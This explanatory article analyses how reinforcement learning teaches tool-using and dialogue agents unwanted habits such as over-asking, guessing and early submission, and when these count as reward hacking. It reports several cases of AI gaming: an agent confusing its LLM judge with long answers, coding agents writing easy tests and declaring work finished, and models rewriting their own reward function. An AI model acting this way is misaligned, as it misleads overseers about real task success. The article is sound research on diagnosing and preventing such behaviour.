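# Reward hacking and unintended interaction habits in reinforcement learning of tool-using and dialogue agents

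## What is an unintended interaction habit, and when is it reward hacking?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several turns, in which it can write to a user, call tools such as a search engine, and submit an answer. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. The score usually covers the outcome, such as a correct answer or a passed test, and rarely how the agent reached it. The agent can therefore learn an interaction habit (a recurring pattern in when it asks, checks, calls tools or stops) that nobody wanted. Some of these habits are reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve, or works against, what the designer wanted. Others are not, and the distinction affects which fixes could work.

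*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "book me a flight next week". The agent can't act on this request yet because the dates, departure airport, budget and traveller's flexibility are missing. On each turn, it can ask the traveller about one of these, search for flights, or commit and book. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar travel game in its training suite, where the agent can only message the user, search or answer. A turn is one move plus the response to it. A trajectory, or rollout, is the full turn-by-turn record of an attempt, and a turn budget caps its length. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on three games from the same suite and allows at most 15 turns.

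The task reward is the score for the outcome. Training needs thousands of conversations, so a second language model, called the user simulator, usually plays the traveller. In the travel game, a fixed rule can determine whether the agent recommended the right option, but other tasks have no such rule. For example, in one of the games that Yao and colleagues use, the agent has to explain the hidden twist in a short story, and a language model, called the judge, scores the explanation against a rubric. Most of the controlled evidence on interaction habits comes from set-ups like these, with simulated users and agents of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it may not apply to real users or to much larger models.

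### From a score to a habit

An agent's policy is the probability it gives to each possible next action, given the conversation so far. Training shifts the policy towards trajectories that scored well. Many of the experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of trajectories for the same task and compares each with the rest. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

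A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here R is the reward of one trajectory. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it never reaches zero. A positive advantage makes the actions in that trajectory more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose the agent attempts the flight booking four times, and a correct booking earns a reward of 1.

| Rollout | What the agent did | R | A |
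|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for dates and airport, searched, booked the right flight | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Asked for dates and airport, asked the traveller to confirm the airport again, searched, booked the right flight | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Guessed the airport, booked the wrong flight | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Asked for dates and airport, searched, entered the wrong date | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each advantage is +1 or −1. The pointless confirmation in rollout 2 gets the same +1 as the good questions around it. The good questions in rollout 4 get −1 because of a later mistake; Kong and colleagues call such cases "honorable failures". Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, train a 7-billion-parameter model this way, with four rollouts per task, and point out that a useful question and a redundant one in the same rollout receive the same advantage.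 If all four rollouts had ended in the right booking, every advantage would be zero and the group would produce no update, so nothing would discourage the pointless confirmation. Some variants of GRPO, including those of Yao and colleagues and Qian and colleagues, assign credit to each turn separately.

### Over-asking, under-asking and early submission

To judge whether a question is excessive, we need to know its value. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure from decision theory. Let V be the expected utility of the best action the agent could commit to now, given its beliefs about what the user wants. The value of a question is V after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the current V. The paper then subtracts a penalty for the user's time and effort to get the net value. The same calculation works for a tool call, where the penalty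 is for money, delay or a turn out of the budget.

Over-asking is asking the user for information or confirmation when the net value of doing so is negative. Under-asking is acting on a guess when an available question had a positive net value. Early submission is submitting a final answer while the turn budget still allows a question or tool call with a positive net value.

An agent over-asks if it asks for the departure airport after the traveller has named it. It under-asks if it assumes the traveller is leaving from London and spends six turns comparing fares from there, even though it has not submitted anything. An agent submits early if it knows every preference but books the first fare it sees when another search would probably find a better one. This is not under-asking, because the traveller had nothing to add.

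All of this turns on what the agent could expect at the time. A question can be well worth asking and still draw a useless reply. Some surplus questions are easy to spot even so. *LHAW* (2026), a work on long tasks from which information is missing, flags repeated questions, requests for information that the task prompt already contains, and sets of questions out of proportion to the improvement they bring. A request for something already in the prompt has no information value at all. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general rule: if an answer changes neither the agent's beliefs, nor what it has authority to do, nor the value of its later actions, the pure information value of the question cannot be positive. (The question might still be polite.)

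The simple formula looks only one step ahead, so it can miss part of a question's value. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that a question with little immediate value can still be useful if its answer makes good follow-up questions possible. The answer to "Is this trip for work?" may not change the booking by itself, but a yes makes it worth asking about the employer's fare rules. The value of a question should therefore include everything the agent could do after the answer. Researchers can approximate this in a simulator. Khebour and Krishnaswamy copy the environment at a given moment, play out both asking and answering from there, and compare the returns.

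The burden a question places on a person varies with the situation, as does the value of asking it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person, where searching for a missing fact on one task keeps the person free to help with the others. A question that is reasonable when the person has time can therefore be over-asking when they are busy.

### When a guess is also a question

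One action can fall under two of these headings. In Function-Gym, another game from the UserRL suite, the agent must work out a hidden arithmetic function of four numbers. It can probe the function with inputs it chooses, and it has to predict the output for one test input. A right answer earns 1 and ends the game, while the game continues after a wrong answer, which earns 0.

Yao and colleagues count submitting an answer as an interaction with the user, who has to check it, and probing as an interaction with the environment only. In one trace they show, an agent trained with UserRL probed for a few turns, submitted a wrong answer, and then kept guessing and reading the verdicts until its budget ran out. Each of those guesses was an early submission, because the agent could have run an informative probe instead, and also over-use of the user, because the agent was in effect asking for confirmation.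 The verdicts gave the agent little information, since the answer is a decimal number and "wrong" rules out only one of very many values.

Guessing in order to hear a correction is sometimes reasonable. In the shopping test of *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a question uses up some of the shopper's patience, and a refused purchase uses up twice as much. But a shopper who refuses a product also explains what is wrong with it, so an agent that is already fairly sure may do better to show the product than to ask.

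### Hacking, unselected habits and incomplete learning

Watching an agent guess repeatedly does not reveal why it does so. In a hypothetical example, the designer wants solved tasks and counts each submission the user must check as a loss of 0.05, but the training reward covers only solved tasks. A careful policy probes first, makes one submission per task and solves 70% of tasks, so its true value is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 per task. A guessing policy averages five submissions per task.

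Guessing is reward hacking if it solves 75% of tasks, because it then earns more reward than care does (0.75 against 0.70) but has lower true value (0.50 against 0.65). Further training on the same reward will tend to strengthen it. If guessing solves 70%, the two policies earn equal reward. The agent guesses because it started out that way or drifted into it, and the reward does not discourage the habit. If guessing solves only 60%, it is worse by both the reward and the designer's standard, and the agent has not learned the better behaviour.

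*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that π′ scores higher than π on one function and lower on the other. A tie on either function does not count, so a habit that earns nothing extra falls outside the definition. The definition also excludes incomplete learning, which Skalse and colleagues mention separately as the well-known tendency of reinforcement learning to settle on policies that are suboptimal even by the reward in use.

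Their main theorem is that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The guessing example illustrates why. On a single task that the agent either solves or fails, 15 checks at 0.05 each total 0.75, less than the reward of 1 for success, so leaving the user's effort out of the reward can never reverse the ranking of two outcomes. Across a thousand tasks, success rates can differ by small amounts, so when effort is left out, a policy can earn more reward by succeeding two percentage points more often, even if it requires much more checking. Nearly every task reward is therefore hackable in principle, but whether a particular habit is hacking depends on whether it earned more reward than some better-behaved alternative.

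Measured cases are harder to classify than invented ones. A wrong answer in Function-Gym doesn't reduce the reward, so guessing should increase it. Yao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with and without behaviour regularisers, which are reward terms aimed at a specific habit. Without them, calls on the user rose from 21% to 38% of the agent's actions, and the share of test tasks it solved rose from 69% to 72%. This looks like reward hacking, but the test set has only 78 tasks, so the improvement amounts to two tasks. In the same comparison at 1.7 billion parameters, the agent without regularisers solved three more. These differences are too small to rule out that the extra guessing earned nothing. The story-twist game is a clearer case. An agent learned to submit long answers that confused the judge, and its high training score dropped sharply when a stronger model took over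 the judging.

Unselected habits are easiest to see in a model that has had no training on the task reward. Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow instructions and chat) a set of shopping dialogues, in some of which the user's words could refer to several items. The model asked something in 52% of the dialogues that needed no question and asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as offering to put an item in the cart. Its accuracy was 78.2%, against 79.2% for a policy that never asks. A reward for accuracy alone would therefore do little to discourage the useless questions, because the difference is only one percentage point. Khebour and Krishnaswamy also subtract 0.1 from the reward for each question, which gives the model a mean reward of 0.486, against 0.584 for the policy that never asks.

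The untrained model also matters because task-reward training does not cause every odd question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also start from instruction-tuned models, which often commit to a single reading of an unclear request. In their experiments with prompting alone, models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. GRPO does little to change a habit that appears in every rollout of a group, because the group's advantages sum to zero and the updates for and against the habit roughly cancel.

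The same shopping dialogues provide a clear example of incomplete learning. The agent earned +1 for naming the right item, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.1 for each question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy ran GRPO five times from a checkpoint that had learned to imitate an ideal questioner and earned a reward of 0.938. In one of the runs, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that called for two or more, and its reward had fallen to 0.881. This habit cannot be reward hacking, because it earned less than the behaviour the agent started with.

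An agent that is stuck can also look like it is hacking its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put models into small grid games that have an observed reward and a hidden one closer to the designer's intent. In a boat race, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game, fell into a loop of stepping on and off one rewarded tile. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking. Yet Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, averaged more observed reward (24.07 against 9.43) and more hidden reward (48.42 against 12.66). The loop was a poor way to collect even the observed reward, so it is closer to incomplete learning.

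Their account of training fits that reading. Models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters started out competent, got stuck in a locally rewarding strategy, and never found the better one. The gap between observed and hidden reward also widened during training, so both diagnoses can be true. An agent can exploit the reward relative to its starting point and still miss a policy that would do better on every measure.

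*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a rival definition of reward hacking that would exclude many interaction habits. It compares the outcome of training with a base policy, which could be the agent before training. The training reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy by the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. The 4-billion-parameter agent trained with the UserRL method solved 53% of the Function-Gym test tasks, while an untrained model twice its size solved 5%. Unless each check greatly burdens the user, the trained agent is an improvement, and its guessing habit would not count as hacking under the *Correlated Proxies* definition. The comparison that Skalse and colleagues make is more useful for interaction habits, because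 the complaint is usually that training could have produced an equally capable but less demanding agent.

Either way, diagnosing the habit requires knowing the training reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which models learn in training, from specification gaming in deployment, where a model exploits flaws in the task as stated. People outside the company that trained a commercial agent can observe the habit but usually cannot see the reward, so they cannot tell which of the three explanations applies.

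### Tampering is something else

None of the habits above requires the agent to alter the system that scores it. In reward tampering, the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the distinction between tampering and other gaming "somewhat imprecise". The story-twist game illustrates this imprecision, because the agent made the scoring unreliable by confusing the judge, without altering any code.

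Clear-cut tampering seems to be rare when models aren't directly trained to do it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models went through a series of increasingly gameable tasks and then, in a new setting, rewrote their own reward function less than 1% of the time. Retraining and harmlessness training did not remove the behaviour. Such a training sequence may not arise naturally, according to the review, whereas over-asking and early guessing do not require one.

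Some practitioners reserve the word "hacking" for exploiting loopholes. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, describes agents that guess which tests an evaluation will run, write a couple of easy ones themselves, and declare the job finished when those pass. Fu doesn't call this reward hacking because the agents change no assertions and hard-code no expected values. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly ties the term to exploiting the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. Under the test of Skalse and colleagues, stopping early is hacking, even without tampering, if thin work scores higher than thorough work, and an unselected habit if they score the same. Fu reports observations from training and evaluating large agents but does not compare those scores.

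Whether a habit counts as reward hacking also does not depend on what the agent represents about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, use "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader (a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They hold that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model can learn a narrow heuristic of marking difficult tests as skipped without reasoning about a grader, and an agent can likewise learn to keep guessing until the user says yes.

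## Why does a reward for finishing the task teach these habits?

A reward for finishing the task implicitly sets a penalty for every question, tool call and wrong submission, and that penalty is zero unless the designer specifies one. Some over-asking, under-asking and early submission is a good response to those penalties. The rest comes from how crudely training assigns credit and from regularities in the training environment.

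### The price of a question

Suppose a traveller is leaving from either Heathrow or Gatwick, and the agent's best guess is right with probability p. A correct booking earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and each question costs c. Guessing earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. If one question settles the matter, asking earns 1 − c. Asking therefore pays when

2(1 − p) > c

The left side is what the answer is worth to the agent, and subtracting c gives the net value of asking. Paek and Horvitz (2000) took this approach in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, long before language-model agents existed. Their system estimates the probability of each possible user intention, then acts or asks, whichever has the higher expected utility. Khebour and Krishnaswamy use the rewards above, with c = 0.1, in their shopping dialogues.

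| Price of a question (c) | Ask when p is below | Best move with two equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Ask |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | Guess |

When c = 0, asking raises the agent's expected reward if it has any doubt at all, even if it is 99.9% sure of the airport. Such a question is reward hacking if it bothers the traveller enough. An agent that is completely certain gets the same reward whether or not it asks, so training doesn't discourage the needless question. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) warns that without a penalty for extra steps an agent could "ask clarifying questions forever", since each answer makes a correct final answer more likely.

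With c = 0.1, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95% sure. If two items in the shop fit the customer's words equally well, a question that distinguishes them raises the expected reward by 1, minus the 0.1 penalty for asking. An agent that guesses in these dialogues has therefore failed to learn the behaviour that the reward strongly favours.

If the penalty c for asking a question is above 1, the agent should guess even between two equally likely airports. Few designers would penalize a single question that heavily, but penalties add up. If the agent needs three questions to tell two readings of a request apart, and each carries a penalty of 0.4, the total is 1.2 and guessing is again the better choice.

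The threshold also depends on how bad a mistake is. If a wrong answer earns −L instead of −1, asking is worthwhile when (1 + L)(1 − p) > c. Many task rewards give 0 for a wrong answer, which lowers the threshold from 95% to 90% at c = 0.1. For a non-refundable ticket, a mistake might be nine times as bad as a correct booking is good, so the agent should keep asking until it is 99% sure. An agent trained on +1 and −1 would stop asking at 95%, too early for the traveller, even if it had learned its reward perfectly.

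Mukherjee and colleagues describe another way to penalize questions. They multiply the quality of the final answer by γⁿ, where n is the number of questions and γ is a discount slightly below 1. If a correct answer has quality 1 and a wrong one has quality 0, asking one question that ensures a correct answer raises the expected reward when γ > p, where p is the chance of answering correctly without asking. A discount of 0.95 gives the same threshold as the fixed penalty of 0.1 per question did with rewards of +1 and −1.

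A discount and a flat penalty for asking questions differ on hard tasks. Suppose a question would raise the chance of success only from 10% to 12%. With a discount of 0.95, the expected reward is 0.114 for asking and 0.10 for not asking, so the agent does better by asking. With a flat penalty of 0.05 and the same 0-or-1 scoring, the expected reward for asking is only 0.07, so the agent does better by not asking. A discount removes a share of the expected reward, so it penalizes questions least when the agent will probably fail anyway. A user might well find those questions the most annoying.

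This arithmetic doesn't affect an agent that learns purely by imitation. Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example decisions, treats an unneeded question and a wrong answer as the same kind of mismatch with the examples. The model learns to copy the same decisions whatever the penalty for asking a question.

### When wrong answers are free

The penalty for a wrong submission can also affect which habits the agent learns. Suppose the agent has to find which of four equally likely answers is correct, and a wrong submission carries no penalty and doesn't end the task. The agent can submit the four answers one at a time, or it can ask two yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities, and then submit. Both approaches always succeed eventually.

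| Rule | Guess in turn | Ask two questions, then submit |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited submissions, no discount | 1 | 1 |
| Unlimited submissions, discount of 0.8 per turn | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| One submission, no discount | 0.25 | 1 |

Under the discount, a correct answer on turn t earns 0.8 to the power t − 1. Guessing is equally likely to succeed on turn one, two, three or four, so it earns an average of (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512)/4, or about 0.74. Questioning always succeeds on turn three and earns 0.64. The penalty for slowness encourages guessing here because guessing takes only 2.5 turns on average, although each turn produces a submission that somebody has to check.

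Guessing loses this advantage when there are more possible answers. With eight equally likely answers and the same discount, guessing earns 0.52 and questioning earns 0.51. With sixteen, guessing earns 0.30 and questioning earns 0.41. Trying answers one by one is therefore sensible only for short lists. When the number of possible answers is vast, unpenalized retries encourage guessing for a different reason. Once the agent has run out of better ideas, a guess on each remaining turn adds a small chance of reward and risks nothing.

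The UserRL suite, in which one agent kept guessing until its turns ran out, has several of these features. Qian and colleagues allow up to 16 turns and set no penalty per step. In the story-twist game, an explanation earns only its improvement over the best one so far. Three explanations that score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 earn 0.3, 0 and 0.2. The total equals the best score, so the bad second attempt uses a turn but doesn't reduce the reward.

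Qian and colleagues also compared scoring a whole trajectory by adding up the rewards from all turns with a version that discounts rewards that arrive later. With discounting, their 8-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the test tasks in the hidden-function game, compared with 27% without it. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 33% with discounting and 23% without. The test set is small, so these differences amount to twelve tasks for the larger model and eight for the smaller one. Discounting evidently helped the agents make progress sooner. But each turn reduces the value of later rewards equally, whether the agent uses it for an informative probe or a hopeful guess, so discounting can't be relied on to remove guessing.

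A penalty for wrong submissions directly discourages guessing. In the four-answer example without a discount, an agent that guesses makes 1.5 wrong submissions on average, while one that asks needs two questions. If the penalty is d for each wrong submission and c for each question, asking is better when 2c < 1.5d, so the penalty for a wrong submission has to be more than a third larger than the penalty for a question. If a designer penalizes questions but not wrong submissions, the agent gets more reward by guessing.

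### One score for the whole trajectory

Even with sensible penalties, GRPO gives every action in a trajectory the same advantage. Suppose the shopping rewards are applied to a group of four rollouts. In one, the agent asks a useful question and answers correctly, earning 0.9. In another, it does the same but adds a redundant question, earning 0.8. In the other two, it guesses wrongly and earns −1 each. The advantages are +1.05, +0.95, −1.00 and −1.00. The redundant question is therefore strongly reinforced, because its penalty only lowers the advantage from 1.05 to 0.95.

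Over many groups, answering straight after the useful question will do slightly better than asking again, so whole-trajectory credit can eventually teach the right number of questions. But the difference of 0.1 for a question is hard to detect amid the noise from right and wrong answers, which differ by nearly 2. And in any group where both successful rollouts include the redundant question, nothing in that group discourages it.

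The penalty for asking a question has more effect once the agent rarely fails. If all four rollouts succeed and two of them include the redundant question, the rewards are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a penalty of 0.1 count as much as the difference between success and failure, and a penalty of 0.01 would give the same advantages.

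Some developers limit this magnification. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a language model for English and eight Indian languages built by the company Gnani.AI. In one experimental version, they keep the standard deviation in the formula from falling below 0.05, so that tiny reward differences can't cause large updates. In the example, this floor would shrink the effect of a 0.01 penalty to about a tenth of its size. A designer who sets a small penalty for questions could cancel most of its effect by adding such a floor, without noticing.

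Raj and colleagues discard groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, and sample new ones. This keeps the training batch full of useful comparisons. But if asking questions carries no penalty, the agent still gets no training signal about how it solves the tasks it always solves, and those may be the tasks where extra questions are least needed.

GRPO isn't the only method that gives every action equal credit. Mukherjee and colleagues propose a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded conversations and weights each one by its reward, so every action in a conversation gets the same credit. In the basic version, no reward is negative, so the agent is trained to imitate a redundant question in any conversation with a positive reward. A second version compares each reward with the average for the same task, so training can discourage the actions in below-average conversations.

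An obvious remedy is to score each turn separately, but this has been harder than it sounds. Qian and colleagues found that using the raw reward of each turn quickly led training to collapse. They point to a game in which the agent must guess what the user is thinking of. A good question there earns nothing when the agent asks it, and pays off only later by narrowing the possibilities. They also tried passing later rewards back to earlier turns, which favours turns close to the payoff even if the decisive question came much earlier. Another variant raised the credit of turns with no reward, but it raised all of them equally, so an insightful question and an irrelevant one got the same credit. Their best results came from treating all the turns in a trajectory alike. (Other methods reward a turn for the information it brings.)

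Khebour and Krishnaswamy provide another reason to think coarse credit isn't the only cause. Besides GRPO, they trained their shopping agent with ArCHer, in which a critic estimates the value of each message separately. In episodes that call for two questions, the ArCHer agent asked exactly two and then answered correctly 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the GRPO agent and 86% for the imitation-trained model from which both had started. Per-message credit preserved the skill no better than whole-trajectory credit, at least in this adaptation of ArCHer to a 7-billion-parameter model.

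### Behaviour that never comes up

GRPO changes the probabilities of actions that the agent took. If the agent never asks a question in any rollout, questions get no direct update, however valuable they would have been. Rare behaviour has nearly the same problem, because few groups of rollouts include it. If an agent asks a question in 1% of its rollouts, the chance that a group includes a question is 4% with the four rollouts that Khebour and Krishnaswamy use, 8% with the eight that Qian and colleagues use, and 15% with the sixteen that Raj and colleagues use for their released model. If a task takes two good questions and the agent asks each with an independent probability of 1%, only one rollout in 10,000 will contain both.

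An agent that asks must also be able to use the reply. Suppose the agent is choosing between two equally likely airports, with a penalty of c = 0.1 for asking, but uses the traveller's reply only once in 25 times and otherwise guesses. Asking raises its chance of a correct booking from 50% to 52%, which adds 0.04 to its expected reward. This is less than the penalty, so training will make the agent ask less often. An agent that used every reply would gain 0.9 after the penalty, but this one may stop asking before it learns to do so. A penalty meant to prevent over-asking can therefore cause under-asking if the designer applies it too early.

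The closest evidence comes from how Qian and colleagues start training. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned their models on 1,000 successful conversations from each of five games, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both agent and user. These models kept improving during reinforcement learning, with gains above 100% on some tasks, while models without the fine-tuning levelled off early at a lower score. One would expect this if the models that weren't fine-tuned rarely produced useful interaction for reinforcement learning to reward. But the examples also taught the models the format for messages, searches and answers, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

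An agent can also lose a skill it already has because the training tasks seldom need it. In the shopping experiment, two-thirds of the 11,082 real training episodes need no question, and only about 9% need two or more. Khebour and Krishnaswamy generated 18,600 synthetic episodes to teach the agent to ask multiple questions during imitation learning, but used only the real episodes for reinforcement learning. That may have contributed to the GRPO run in which the agent stopped asking second questions, since more than 90% of the episodes gave it no chance to learn that the reward favoured asking them. However, the agent kept the skill in the other four GRPO runs, which used the same data.

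### Changing only the reward

The clearest experiment on how the form of the reward changes behaviour concerns tool calls. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, train agents of 14 and 32 billion parameters in automatically generated environments, where each tool is a piece of Python code and each task splits into sub-tasks with known answers. There is no user to consult. If a task has n sub-tasks and the agent solves k of them with m tool calls, three rewards are possible:

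- Recall is k/n, the share of the sub-tasks that the agent solved.
- Precision is k/m, the number of solved sub-tasks per tool call.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which simplifies to 2k/(m + n).

(The formula for precision also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Here is how the three would score some invented attempts at a task with four sub-tasks:

| Attempt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
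|---|---|---|---|
| Solves 4 with 40 calls | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Solves 4 with 8 calls | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Solves 3 with 4 calls | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Solves 1 with 1 call | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Tian and colleagues trained an agent with each of the three rewards, keeping the starting model, data, sampling settings and GRPO procedure the same. With recall alone, the agent made more and more tool calls, the number of turns per task quickly became extremely large, and training eventually collapsed. With precision alone, the number of turns fell sharply as the agent made fewer tool calls. It did badly on tasks that needed several steps, and training again collapsed, though later. With F1, the number of turns settled and training remained stable.

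The formulas account for the direction of each change. Suppose one more tool call would solve another sub-task with probability q. Under recall, the call raises the expected reward whenever q is above zero, and a useless call doesn't lower the reward, just as a question doesn't when c = 0. Under precision, the call raises the expected reward only if q is higher than the agent's precision so far. An agent whose first call succeeds has a precision of 1, which no further call can improve, so its best policy is to solve one easy sub-task and stop. Under F1, the call raises the expected reward if q is more than half the current F1. The agent in the third row of the table, which has solved three sub-tasks with four calls, should try again if its chance of success is above 37.5%.

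The formulas don't explain why the training runs collapsed instead of settling into a bad habit. Tian and colleagues attribute the collapse under recall to increasingly long trajectories, which destabilised the updates. They had also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, the same rewards might have produced milder versions of these habits.

F1 can also favor incomplete work. In the table, solving three sub-tasks with four calls scores higher than solving all four with eight. Someone who needs the whole task done would prefer the opposite ranking. F1 suits experiments in which partial results are useful and every tool call uses about the same resources, but in other settings it could teach an agent to leave the hardest sub-task undone.

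The environment must also let the agent make the mistakes that the reward penalises. Tian and colleagues normally add irrelevant tools to each task, some very similar to the right ones and others very different. Offering only the correct tools led to the worst performance of the three set-ups they compared. They attribute this to the agent never having to reject a plausible but wrong tool, which left the precision part of the reward with little to penalise.

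The results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, fit this account. Reinforcement learning with F1 raised the 14-billion-parameter model's overall multi-turn score from 48.5 to 58.1, while the number of steps per sub-task hardly changed (3.1 before and 3.2 after). Most of the increase came from tasks in which a needed tool is missing, where the score rose from 25.5 to 56.0. In tasks where the request leaves out a value that the tool needs, the score rose only from 48.0 to 48.5, and the larger model's score rose from 46.0 to 48.5. The natural response to a missing value is to ask the user, but the agents had trained in environments without a user.

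### Habits that come from the environment

An agent can also pick up a convention that the designer neither rewarded nor penalised. Raj and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four kinds of task: mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured output and workplace tool use. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer. After training, the share of its answers in English on a reading test in Indian languages rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. During training, answers in English had earned 0.17 more reward on average, almost entirely on the structured-output and workplace tasks. English was apparently correlated with success on some tasks, and the agent carried it over to others where it was unwanted.

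In a separate, unreleased version, Raj and colleagues added a reward for using the requested language, a penalty for repetition and a set of instruction-following tasks in Indian languages. This version learned a habit that concerns interaction more directly: it almost stopped making parallel tool calls. A parallel call is one message that contains several calls at once, such as a request for the weather in both Delhi and Chennai. These are the scores on a later version of the Berkeley leaderboard:

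| Test category | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel calls | 69.5 | 0.5 |
| Parallel calls with several different tools | 80.0 | 0.5 |
| Single call (Python) | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| One call, chosen from several tools | 81.0 | 93.0 |
| Multi-turn tasks | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| Overall | 53.8 | 51.2 |

The agent could still work out which calls a task needed and write them correctly. It usually sent one call where the test expected two in the same message, and in 95 of the 96 cases that Raj and colleagues examined, it made the missing call on the next turn. They say the agent learned to take one action per turn because the training environment always followed a call with an observation, the result that the tool returns.

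That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the environment and training again. Several parts of the training had changed at once, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Still, the rewards would have done little to discourage the habit. The workplace tasks were scored on whether the sequence of calls was correct, and the designers had switched off the length penalty, so splitting two calls over two turns probably didn't lower the reward. Working one call at a time may even have helped, because the agent could read each result before choosing the next call, and its score on multi-turn tasks rose by 24 points.

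Raj and colleagues don't report whether calling tools one at a time earned more reward in training than calling them in parallel, so the habit could be reward hacking or one that the reward didn't favor.

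## How can the habits be measured and detected?

An agent can book the right flight after one question or after five, so the final score is little help in identifying its habits. Researchers count what the agent did along the way and compare that count with, for example, the number of questions the task needed, the agent's count earlier in training, or its score from another judge.

### Comparing questions asked with questions needed

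Khebour and Krishnaswamy can work out how many questions each request needs in their shopping dialogues. A program is given the item the customer wants. It asks about the attribute, such as brand or price, that best divides the remaining items, and repeats this until only one item fits. The number of questions it asks is the reference for that dialogue. A clear request, which fits only one item, has a reference of zero.

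Suppose we had the same reference for ten flight bookings, of which the first five are clear and the rest ambiguous:

| Booking | Questions needed | Questions asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | Wrong |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | Wrong |

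The bookings need 0.6 questions on average, and the agent asks 0.6 on average. Yet it asks the right number in only four of the ten. The measures that Khebour and Krishnaswamy use expose the problem:

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the episodes with a question, the share that were ambiguous | 3/6 |
| Recall | Of the ambiguous episodes, the share with a question | 3/5 |
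| Ask F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.55 |
| Over-asking rate | Of the clear episodes, the share with a question | 3/5 |
| Under-asking rate | Of the ambiguous episodes, the share without a question | 2/5 |
| Hallucinated certainty | Of the ambiguous episodes, the share answered wrongly without a question | 1/5 |
| Hit | Share of all episodes in which the agent stopped after exactly the needed number | 4/10 |
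| Hit-and-correct | Share of all episodes with a hit and a right answer | 3/10 |

In booking 9 the agent guessed correctly, so the episode counts as under-asking but not as hallucinated certainty. Booking 7 counts as a hit but not as a hit-and-correct, since the agent asked the right number of questions but chose the wrong flight, perhaps because it asked about the wrong thing.

Ask F1 measures only whether the agent asked any questions, so the agent gets full credit on Booking 10 for asking one question when it needed two. This can hide a serious failure, as in the GRPO run where the shopping agent stopped asking second questions but its Ask F1 stayed at 1.000. Similarly, the over-asking rate leaves out surplus questions in ambiguous episodes. Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore also report a grid of questions needed against questions asked, with the accuracy in each cell, which shows both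 kinds of error and how much they matter.

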